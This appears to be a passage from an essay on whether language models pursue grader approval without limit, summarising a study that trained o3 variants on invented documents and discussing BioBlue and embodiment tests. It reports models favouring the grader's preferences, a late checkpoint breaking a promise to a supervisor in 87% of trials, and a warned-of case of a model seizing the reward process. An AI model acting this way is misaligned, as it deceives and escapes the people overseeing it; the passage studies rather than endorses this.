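*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the grader's preferences from the developer's. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it believes its grader likes,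 the model is following the grader.

They applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and an invented European law grew during training. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the balance changed much less. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

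Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only with that tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

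Each task puts a ceiling on such a want, because a program that passes every test cannot pass any more. But full marks on one task do not make the next less rewarding, so the want, much like the Atari program's pursuit of points, is not satiated from one task to the next. Even within a task, a model that is unsure what its grader checks can always take another precaution. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case a model might try to take control of the reward process.

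Approval-seeking also depends on having a grader. A model that seeks approval to protect some other goal has no reason to keep seeking it once graders cannot affect that goal. If a model seeks approval for its own sake, removing the grader leaves it with nothing to pursue, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. In both cases, the change comes from losing the grader or its influence, rather than from getting enough approval.

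The experiments measured whose preference the model followed but didn't test how much approval would satisfy it. Researchers could test this by telling a model halfway through a task that it has already received full marks and that nobody will grade the rest. A model with a bounded want for approval should then stop tailoring its work to the grader and, at least for a while, give less weight to the grader's preferences in the next task.

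### A style, or something that governs?

Language models may have inherited the balanced, satiable pattern of human values only as a way of writing. If so, they could explain why nobody should pursue a single goal without limit and still pursue one that way themselves. Alternatively, the pattern may govern what they choose, even over long tasks.

The first reading is too weak. Emotion vectors change what Claude chooses, some models give up points as the stated pain gets worse, and the models in *BioBlue* often managed both levels well for dozens of steps. But the second reading has little support where it matters most. The same models failed to keep the levels balanced later in the run, although the instructions and penalties were still in their context. The results for o3 suggest that further training by reward can also make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects its grader to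 reward.

I think the inherited pattern probably does influence choices, but everything else in the conversation, including the model's own earlier answers, also influences them and can outweigh it. Human hunger is harder to override because it returns and interrupts whatever the person is doing. A language model has no such interruption unless someone builds one.

A better test would have the model do a task while its needs changed in the background. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, which Damasio co-wrote, proposes a similar test for models that handle images as well as text. The model would have simulated energy, temperature and stressors such as pain, and would sometimes have to put off its task to rest or look for food. The proposal has no results yet. Researchers could make the test harder by showing the model its energy level only when it queries it. A model that had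 inherited balance only as a style of writing might describe the importance of rest but fail to check its energy level.

An engineer could also have a separate program do the checking and interrupt the model whenever its energy was low, somewhat as a full bladder interrupts a person. The model would then have to respond sensibly to one need at a time, which even the two small models in *BioBlue* could mostly do.
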